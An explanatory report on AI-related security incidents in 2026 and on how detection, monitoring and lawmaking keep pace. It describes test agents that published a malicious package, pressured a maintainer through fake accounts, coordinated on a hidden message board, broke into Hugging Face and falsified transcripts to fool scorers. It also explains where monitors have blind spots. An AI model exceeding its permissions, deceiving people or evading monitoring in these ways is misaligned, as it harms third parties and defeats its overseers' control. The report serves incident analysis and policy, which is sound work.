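In February 2026, an account that described itself as an autonomous AI agent attacked seven software projects, including Trivy. The blogger Robert reports that it succeeded against at least four of them. The description is weak evidence of autonomy, because anyone can write one. Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, refers to a user behind the account and attributes a second attack on Trivy, in March, to the same attacker, although he wrote while the investigation was still under way. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, considers the link between the two attacks unconfirmed and notes that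 the security company Wiz treats them as separate.

Aqua Security (2026), which owns Trivy, gives a simpler reason for the March attack. The company initially failed to fully contain the first compromise, and attackers reused the access they still had. That mistake would have been just as serious if no AI had been involved.

### A package that spreads itself

Stolen credentials can also let malicious code spread without further human effort. In September 2025, a program called Shai-Hulud infected packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. It stole developers' credentials, then used them to publish infected versions of other packages. Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages on 16 September. A week later, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, put the total above 500. The security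 company Trend Micro traces the outbreak to an email that imitated a security alert from npm.

TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* records that the infected packages have since been removed. They were available for different lengths of time, so no single exposure time can be compared with LiteLLM's two and a half hours. AI had no demonstrated role in the worm's spread, which needed only ordinary automation, but researchers at Palo Alto Networks suspected, with moderate confidence, that a language model had written part of the code.

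Whether such an outbreak grows depends on how quickly defenders remove each infection:

new infections per infected account = infections caused per hour × hours until removal

If an infected account infects another every two hours, removal after one hour gives an average of 0.5 new infections per account, and the outbreak dies out. Removal after four hours gives 2, and the outbreak grows. If AI doubled the speed of infection, defenders would have to halve their removal time to keep the number of new infections per account the same. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that the "Mini Shai-Hulud" attack hit more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages in May 2026, so tighter publishing rules had not ended the problem.

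### Two tests that reached real people

The best evidence that AI systems can attempt supply-chain attacks themselves comes from two safety tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security exercise involving Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and it ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before PyPI's automated defences removed it. One of those systems was a security company's malware scanner. The model obtained credentials from it and used them to get further into the company's systems.

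Anthropic first said the model had believed everything it encountered was simulated, but later decided that this explanation relied too much on the model's own statements. The model had dismissed considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer evidence, it still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when they made the evidence unambiguous.

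Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. It would have missed this attack because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic says its newer live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That improvement is encouraging, but 30% is still high, and models may behave differently outside a simulation.

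The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its own test. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks in July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If the other nine runs were all Mythos 5's, about a fifth of its 43 runs included unauthorised actions.

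In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. When the maintainer did not accept it, the agent used fake identities to pressure him, but he rejected the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas with no part in the test, had warned the maintainer. Demir briefly doubted his conclusion when two accounts run by the agent argued against him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

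AISI found no resulting harm but described the margin between failure and success in several cases as "narrow". Both tests ran without the safeguards that public versions of the models have, and some of AISI's instructions wrongly led agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. The incidents show that a model can attempt a long deception of a real person without being asked to, but under these conditions they can't show how often that would happen in ordinary use. The second fake account also matters because a human fraudster has to spend time playing another supporter, while an agent can add one with almost no effort, and people often trust a view more when several others seem to share it.

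### Why the failures come together

The attacks in March 2026 followed a chain that can also feed itself:

stolen credential → malicious release of a trusted package → installation on many machines → more stolen credentials → more malicious releases

Attackers can get their first credential by exploiting a software flaw or deceiving an employee. In March, an attack spread from Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor. Even if each company had a sensible security policy, LiteLLM still depended on Trivy, and Mercor on LiteLLM.

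Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate safeguards understates the risk when one failure makes the next more likely. Suppose that a login system, a publisher's release process and a customer's check on new software each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a million. But suppose a stolen login gives an attacker a 50% chance of getting through the release process, and a release from a trusted publisher has a 50% chance of passing the customer's check. The probability of a complete failure is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, which is 2,500 times as high.

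Shared packages also expose victims that have nothing else in common to the same attack. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of a break-in each year, about ten are broken into in a typical year, and the chance of more than 30 is below one in a million. If their only risk is a package they all use, which has a 1% chance of compromise each year, then on average all 1,000 are broken into in one year out of 100 and none in the other 99. Both cases average ten break-ins a year, so an insurer or regulator who looked only at the average would miss the difference.

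Security tools are part of the software supply chain too. Trivy is a security scanner, Shai-Hulud briefly infected packages from CrowdStrike, and one of the 15 systems that ran the Mythos 5 package was used to detect malware. AI could also make failures more alike. If thousands of companies use the same model to review code, they will share its mistakes. In AISI's test, the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

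### Defences and their limits

Many publishers on PyPI use tokens that stay valid until someone cancels them, so an attacker can steal one today and use it months later. PyPI recommends a system that issues a short-lived credential for each release, which is less useful to a thief. LiteLLM has since adopted this system. Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, does not solve the problem of stolen tokens. PyPI has required it for publishers since 2024, but the LiteLLM attackers had a stolen token.

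Short-lived credentials help most against slow attackers. If a credential lasts 15 minutes, a thief who needs a day to use it gets nothing, but an automated program that needs two minutes still succeeds. Someone who controls the publisher's release system can also keep requesting new credentials. For AI agents, short lifetimes work best with narrow permissions, so that an agent set up to sort email cannot publish software.

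Signed builds let users check that a package came from the publisher's normal release process. This would have helped with LiteLLM, because the attackers bypassed that process and uploaded their versions directly. LiteLLM now signs its container images, which are ready-to-run copies of its software. But a valid signature doesn't show that software is safe. If the maintainer in AISI's test had accepted the agent's code, that project's next official release could have included the malicious code and still had a valid signature.

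Waiting before installing new releases gives others time to find malicious ones. PyPI suggests a delay of, for example, three days. That would have protected users from the malicious versions of LiteLLM and of telnyx, another package in the same campaign, which PyPI blocked after 3 hours and 42 minutes. The same delay gives a smaller safety margin with Trivy. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns users who downloaded compromised versions at any time during a window of more than three days.

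A delay works only if someone examines the software in the meantime. Security researchers scan new packages without waiting for ordinary users, so a malicious release would still be examined during the delay. But users sent 13 reports about LiteLLM, and some reports like these would be lost if everyone waited. An attacker could also write code that does nothing suspicious for the first week.

The larger problem is that delay conflicts with fast patching. A company that waits three days for every release cannot also repair flaws within 12 hours, as India expects. PyPI's answer is to let security updates skip the wait, and some update tools already do this. The exception is sensible, but it gives attackers a reason to make a malicious release look like an urgent repair. A company can reduce that risk by first testing urgent updates on an isolated machine with no real credentials, though this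 delays the wider rollout by a few hours.

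## How long detection and response take when AI systems cause incidents

The response to an AI incident has six stages: noticing that something is wrong, identifying the source, deciding what to do, containing the damage, informing the people affected and correcting the cause. The stages can overlap, come in a different order or be skipped. For example, a company can shut an intruder out of its network without learning who it was.

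When an AI developer's own system causes an incident, the developer and the victim often have to share the work of detection and response. The victim can see the damage but may not know where it came from, and the developer may not know that anyone was harmed, even though it has the records that would identify the source.

### Which stages software can shorten

Noticing an incident is the easiest stage to automate, because software can read activity logs continuously. Software can also help identify the source by comparing records from many machines, if their owners share them. Once someone decides to act, software can cancel credentials or stop every copy of an agent within seconds.

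The decision to stop something is harder to speed up, because stopping it causes disruption that somebody has to accept. Disconnecting a hospital's network may keep an intruder out but delay operations. A company can make such decisions in advance by writing an automatic rule, but someone with authority has to approve the rule, knowing that it will sometimes stop harmless work.

Deciding when to inform people also takes judgement, since an early notice may be wrong and a late one leaves victims exposed. Correcting the cause can take longest. A software flaw may need only a patch, but if a model learned the harmful behaviour in training, its developer may have to change the training and test the result.

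### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability, called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the behaviour to May. An agent in a training run needed a missing file, so it left a note in a shared service that supplied software packages, asking for the file. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the service became a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission.

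On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the service, responders investigating another alarm found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

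Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Mostly it failed to act, because people noticed the behaviour three times and identified its source within the company on 27 June. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. In fairness to the on-call staff, suspicious activity is hard to interpret during a test in which agents are asked to hack.

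### Seven hundred agents in one attack

On 8 July, OpenAI began ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them joined a new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. More than 50 agents joined within the first few hours. An agent that later coordinated hundreds of others joined about ten hours after the first message.

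Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, so its agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July and ran their first commands on its systems that afternoon. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of those systems to having administrator access across several. About 700 agents took part. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction, 44% of roughly 17,600 recorded actions took place on 11 July, a Saturday.

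Hugging Face's security team had cut off the agents' network access by 14:14 on 13 July, about 58 hours after the first loss of data. Reading the 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would have taken one person 194 hours.

The confirmed damage was small compared with the access the agents gained. They downloaded private code and read five datasets containing test solutions, but Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's view that the agents wanted to steal those solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring software worked. If METR is right, protecting the solutions better would not have removed the agents' main motive.

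### How two companies found they had the same incident

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to AI software that sorts security signals. The exact time of detection is not public. According to the later reconstruction, several security systems produced signals during the attack, but staff did not connect them or raise their priority high enough at the time.

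On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose system it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could still report only that an AI agent framework was responsible.

At 12:03 on 19 July, agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems triggered the company's next alarm. This activity had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Responders began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. The two companies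 then realised that they were investigating the same incident.

Identifying the source therefore took nine days from the break-in, and luck played a part. Software could have matched the two sets of credentials almost instantly if the companies had been comparing their records. But a shared list of stolen credentials would attract thieves, so the system would need careful design.

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of those services directly. Containment took longer than the first announcement suggested. OpenAI stopped all work with the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same model family.

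METR's investigation was independent but limited. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. That account is believable partly because it does not flatter the company, but no outsider has checked whether it is complete.

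### Faster decisions and slower corrections

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying behaviour. Staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would cut the time from alarm to containment from five and a half hours on 19 July to about an hour.

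The more important change is that, under the new procedure, a test stops unless someone shows that it is safe to continue. The test on 27 June kept running because nobody had shown a need to stop it. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company made the claim after learning what to look for, and an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

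Correcting the cause is slower. The July repairs closed particular routes out of the test environment but did not change what the model had learned. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for solutions it reached through unauthorized access. The company was still changing its training, tests and monitoring when it published its report on 26 August, 46 days after the break-in.

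Outside investigators would need a lot of access to check whether such changes work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requirements, including running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Narrower investigations can give the public basic facts sooner, so a sensible compromise would be to publish a short factual report within days and the full investigation months later.

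### Four incidents from 2026

News of three other incidents took longer to reach the people affected or the public. In the first, OpenAI agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The other two happened during tests at Anthropic and Google. Where only the month is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible delays.

| Incident | Start | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | Disclosure | Delay from start to disclosure |
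|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 20 July | 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July to the public | 9 days, 10 days |
| OpenAI agents and the Medicare portal | 18 June | Apparently OpenAI | August, day unknown | 10 September to the government | 84 days |
| Anthropic's test breaches | April, day unknown | PyPI's automated defences for one malicious package, otherwise unknown | Unknown | 30 July | 91 to 120 days from the first |
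| Google's test breach | May, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, day unknown | 93 to 152 days |

OpenAI learned of the Medicare access 44 to 74 days after it happened, then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay, because OpenAI already knew about the access during the second. The company may have spent part of that second delay establishing what had happened.

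The Hugging Face case has the shortest delay, probably because the victim noticed the attack and went public. The other three incidents became known only after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. OpenAI reviewed millions of old training and test runs after the attack, and other developers may also have reviewed their records.

Four cases are too few to give a typical delay, and the sample is biased because the table can't include incidents that nobody has noticed, however long they have lasted. The true average could therefore be much longer.

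### Comparison with human intruders

Security companies call the time between an intruder's entry and detection "dwell time". Mandiant reported a median of 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when the victim discovered the intrusion itself and 26 days when an outsider, such as the police, told the victim. Hugging Face took less than three days, well below the overall median. OpenAI's next alarm came eight days after the break-in, and OpenAI began to stop the tests 54 days after the first warning in May.

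The comparison is rough because dwell time normally measures how long an intruder goes undetected in a victim's network. OpenAI's agents were already inside its systems by design, and the company first had to recognise that they were behaving like intruders. The overall median also includes ransomware cases, which end quickly because the attackers reveal themselves to demand money.

A three-day delay is also worse when the attack needs only 13 hours. Human criminals can move quickly too, and CrowdStrike found that in 2024 they took an average of 48 minutes to get from the first computer they controlled to another. The Hugging Face attack was more unusual for its breadth than for its speed. Most of the agents' actions failed, but hundreds of agents could try different approaches at once and share what worked.

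### What reporting deadlines cover

Some laws now set deadlines for telling the authorities about serious AI incidents.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
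| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; the accompanying voluntary code gives 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | High-risk rules start to apply in December 2027 |

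These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, not when the incident happens. If they started on 20 July in the Hugging Face case, when OpenAI identified its agents, the 72-hour, five-day and 15-day deadlines would have fallen on 23 July, 25 July and 4 August. OpenAI told both Hugging Face and the public by 21 July, but the attack had ended on 13 July.

Suppose the deadlines were instead counted from the earlier date of 5 July, when OpenAI confirmed that agents had taken over an internal service. The 72-hour deadline would then have fallen on 8 July and the five-day deadline on 10 July, both before the break-in. The 15-day deadline would have fallen after it, on 20 July.

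None of these rules clearly required a report on 5 July, because nobody outside OpenAI had yet suffered harm from the takeover. California's definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. METR found that agents had tried to falsify their transcripts, apparently to fool the automated scorer, but it is legally unclear whether this meets California's definition. The EU rules mainly cover models on the market, and the main model in the attack was an internal prototype.

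An early report might not have prevented the attack. The California law keeps these reports out of public records, so Hugging Face would not automatically have received a warning. Someone at the receiving agency would have had to understand the danger and persuade OpenAI to stop, both within days.

Reporting near misses could help other developers check their own tests for the same problem. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A company that reports every odd result would bury the useful reports, so the rules need a threshold. A reasonable threshold would be unauthorised internet access or administrator control that nobody granted.

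### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

Monitoring AI sessions raises the same false-alarm problem as monitoring logins, on a larger scale. Suppose a company runs one million sessions a day and ten of them are harmful. Its monitor detects 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

real alerts = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About 99 of every 100 alerts are again false. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each alert, the company needs about 250 staff hours a day, or more than 30 people working eight-hour shifts. Ten reviewers could check only about a third of the alerts, so if they chose at random, a harmful session would have a one in three chance of being checked that day.

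Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would cut the work to about 27 hours a day. But a company usually does this by making the monitor less sensitive, so it may miss more harmful sessions.

The company could also automatically pause every flagged session until someone has checked it, which would interrupt only about one session in 1,000. This would cause little disruption if the sessions are independent, but a lot if each alert stops a whole training run. The company could therefore pause single sessions automatically and ask a person before stopping anything larger. A person would still have to notice when many small alerts belong to one attack, which Hugging Face's staff at first failed to do.

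### AI that checks the alerts

A second AI system could check the alerts before people see them. Suppose it dismisses 95% of the false alerts and 1% of the real ones. About 50 false alerts and 9.8 real ones would remain, and checking them would take 15 staff hours a day instead of 250.

AI also speeds up investigation after an attack. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The first models it tried, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because their safety filters did not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. If many companies depend on the same AI service, it could refuse all of them during the same emergency.

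Like AI code reviewers, AI monitors can make the same mistakes, especially if the same company trained them on similar data. If two monitors each miss 1% of harmful sessions and the second misses half of what the first one misses, one in 200 harmful sessions gets past both, compared with one in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent.

Shared blind spots also make a large group of attacking agents harder to detect than its size would suggest. If 700 agents attack together and a monitor has an independent 1% chance of detecting each one, the probability that it misses all 700 is less than one in 1,000. But if every agent behaves in a way that the monitor has learned to treat as normal, it can miss them all.

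Agents may also mislead a monitor. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. If so, keeping separate logs worked, and other developers should do it too. A monitor is harder to fool if it reads network records the agent cannot change as well as what the agent writes.

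People can look for blind spots by checking random sessions that raised no alert. This is nearly useless when ten sessions in a million are harmful, because checking 1,000 sessions would have a 1% chance of finding a harmful one. It works much better for widespread behaviour. If the ExploitGym runs had 30,000 agents, for example, the 1,200 on the message board would be 4% of them, and checking 50 random agents would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 1,200.

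## How far capability moves while rules are made

A company can stop a test in minutes, but a legislature usually needs years to pass a law and bring it into effect. The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easy to change early on, when its harms are hard to foresee. By the time the harms are clear, people and companies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

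In 2011, the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that new technologies were arriving faster while legislatures deadlocked, agencies took longer to write rules and courts moved slowly. He said this left some problems under obsolete rules and others under none. Other writers call the mismatch in speed the pacing problem. It predates modern AI, and societies have so far lived with it, but AI could make it worse if it speeds up technology without speeding up lawmaking.

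### When only research speeds up

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this possibility "asymmetric acceleration". If technology advanced ten times as fast, people would not think or learn ten times as fast, and many institutions would still have fixed schedules. If they sped up equally, history would take the same course in a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the uneven speed-up to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

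They also imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

AI could help institutions work faster by drafting bills or summarising thousands of consultation responses. But, as with software repairs, the stages that AI can't shorten would still set a minimum time for the whole process. A court has to hear both sides, and a government needs time in office before voters can judge its record.

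### Growth during a delay

Suppose a capability doubles every d months and a rule takes L months to take effect. The capability reaches twice its starting level after one doubling time, four times after two and eight times after three. The delay contains L/d doubling times, so:

growth during the delay = 2^(L/d)

The table applies this formula to several real intervals, using doubling times of seven and four months, which roughly match METR's long-run and recent figures for time horizons.

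| Interval | Example | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | California's usual deadline for reporting an incident | 5% | 9% |
| 3 months | Regular risk summaries under New York's RAISE Act | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 12 months | Longest time between reviews of a safety framework under the RAISE Act | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | EU AI Act, from entry into force to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 11-fold | 64-fold |
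| 36 months | A proposed freeze on US state AI laws | 35-fold | 512-fold |

By METR's estimates, the time horizon grew 61-fold in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. As a rough check on the formula, this is between the 18-fold and 152-fold growth it gives for the two doubling times.

At the faster rate, capability grows 64-fold over a 24-month delay and 8-fold over a 12-month delay. It grows 9% over a 15-day reporting deadline and 2% over a 72-hour one. Shorter reporting deadlines can therefore limit the damage from an incident, but they do little to help the law keep up with capability.

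However, risk does not rise in proportion to the time horizon. Suppose a harmful task takes a skilled person 40 hours and an AI's chance of success follows METR's curve with a steepness of 1. Doubling the horizon from one hour to two raises the chance of success from about 2% to 5%. Doubling it from 20 hours to 40 raises the chance from 33% to 50%, and doubling it from 320 to 640 raises it only from 89% to 94%. The harm also depends on how many people attempt the task and how well others defend against it. A 64-fold rise in the horizon could therefore change the danger a lot or very little.

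### How long recent laws took

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Just over 63 months passed between the proposal and the start of enforcement, and with a seven-month doubling time, capability would have grown more than 500-fold in that period.

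The EU used some of that time to improve the law. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations, which were still under way when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If the EU had passed the proposal within a year, it would probably have needed to amend the law almost immediately.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after the Commission gained its powers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Analysing the answers may take longer, because the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before its powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

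In late November, the Commission was still gathering information about the year's incidents. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In an open letter, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also warned that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs staff who can check those claims.

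The Act's duties for high-risk uses will take longer still. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved the duties for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up national authorities. The original dates therefore gave the people applying the rules too little time, although the rules already lagged behind the technology. The delay also has a lasting effect, because most high-risk systems in use before the new dates will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

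New York moved faster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect about nine months later, on 1 January 2027. The full delay is longer because legislators first had to draft and negotiate it. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later.

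The RAISE Act also requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Officials should therefore never have to rely on a summary more than about three months old, even though the law itself may stay the same for years. The summaries help only if someone at the agency reads them and has the power to act on them.

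Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits to the kind of duties that New York and California impose, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes. The audits are due to begin in 2028, so capability will grow for at least another year first.

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding certain duties for AI developers. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full revised text.

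Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, and AI was an important issue for many voters. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, still expect that states may move faster than Congress. A federal law that stopped them would need a quick way to update its rules. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Utah lawmaker, opposes a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "Three years is a lifetime in AI." At the same event, Matt Schruers of a technology trade group argued that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies. A freeze would address that problem, but at the formula's rates, capability could grow between 35-fold and 512-fold over its three years.

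### Rules that measure the wrong thing

A law can also become outdated because it measures the wrong thing. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, as did a failed Utah bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A company can estimate training compute before training starts, and the threshold spares small developers from rules meant for the largest ones, but compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

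If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in one of the estimates used to calculate the loop gain, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations after three years using 1/27 of the computing power, or about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. The new model would be as capable as the one that worried legislators, but the law would not cover it. The leading companies would probably stay above the threshold because their training runs keep growing. The uncovered models would come from the developers behind them, including some that release open-weight models.

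*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points to another weakness: capability increasingly rises without a new base model (the trained model on which companies build their products). It divides these "non-model gains" into three groups. Inference gain comes from letting a model use more computing power on each task. Systems gain comes from additions such as software tools or a setup where several agents work together. Asset gain comes from giving a model something its developer did not have, such as classified data or specialised equipment.

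These gains can be large. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by processing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. In Lyptus Research's cybersecurity tests, letting one model process five times as much text more than tripled its time horizon. At the doubling time Lyptus measured, new models would have needed about ten months to produce the same gain.

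A safety test before release can therefore be accurate at the time but understate the risk six months later. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that New York's count of computing operations includes any later fine-tuning or modification by the developer. But a customer can improve the model's performance without adding to that count, by giving it better tools or more time to work. The developer may not know about the improvement, and once someone publishes the method, others can easily copy it.

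Critics of this argument can point out that many of the most impressive results still used models at or near the frontier, so controlling those models still matters. Goemans and colleagues agree and want rules for AI systems, companies, agents and cloud services to supplement rules for models. They all work at GovAI or Google DeepMind, a frontier developer that could benefit from sharing responsibility with its customers. But they also favour closer attention to how developers manage risk, so their proposal would not simply shift responsibility away from developers.

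Fixed categories also encourage avoidance. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies may split up or relabel a system to keep it out of a high-risk category. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens, but companies have an incentive to do it if compliance is expensive.

Some rules avoid technical numbers. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban applies when such images are a reasonably foreseeable result and the system's safeguards do not reliably prevent them. The law's introductory text says that adequate safeguards should reflect the state of the art, so the standard can rise without a new vote. But a company may not know whether its safeguards are good enough until a regulator or court decides.

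### Why slow rules may be fast enough

Comparing the speed of capability growth with that of lawmaking may exaggerate the problem, because a capability has little effect until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development and adoption of products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in areas such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and safety rules already apply.

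If harm follows adoption, the formula should use the doubling time of adoption. Suppose hospitals' use of AI for serious decisions doubles every three years. During a two-year delay, that use would grow 1.6-fold, compared with 64-fold for a capability that doubles every four months. Regulators could learn from the first hospitals' mistakes and write rules before most of the others followed.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. Bengio and colleagues found that people had taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. But in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably less than 10% of the population used AI. Weekly use is also a poor measure of how much people rely on AI. Asking a chatbot for a recipe counts as use, but it requires much less trust than letting an AI system choose a patient's treatment. Software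 releases rose only slightly despite a surge in coding, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that faster work does not immediately change what reaches the public.

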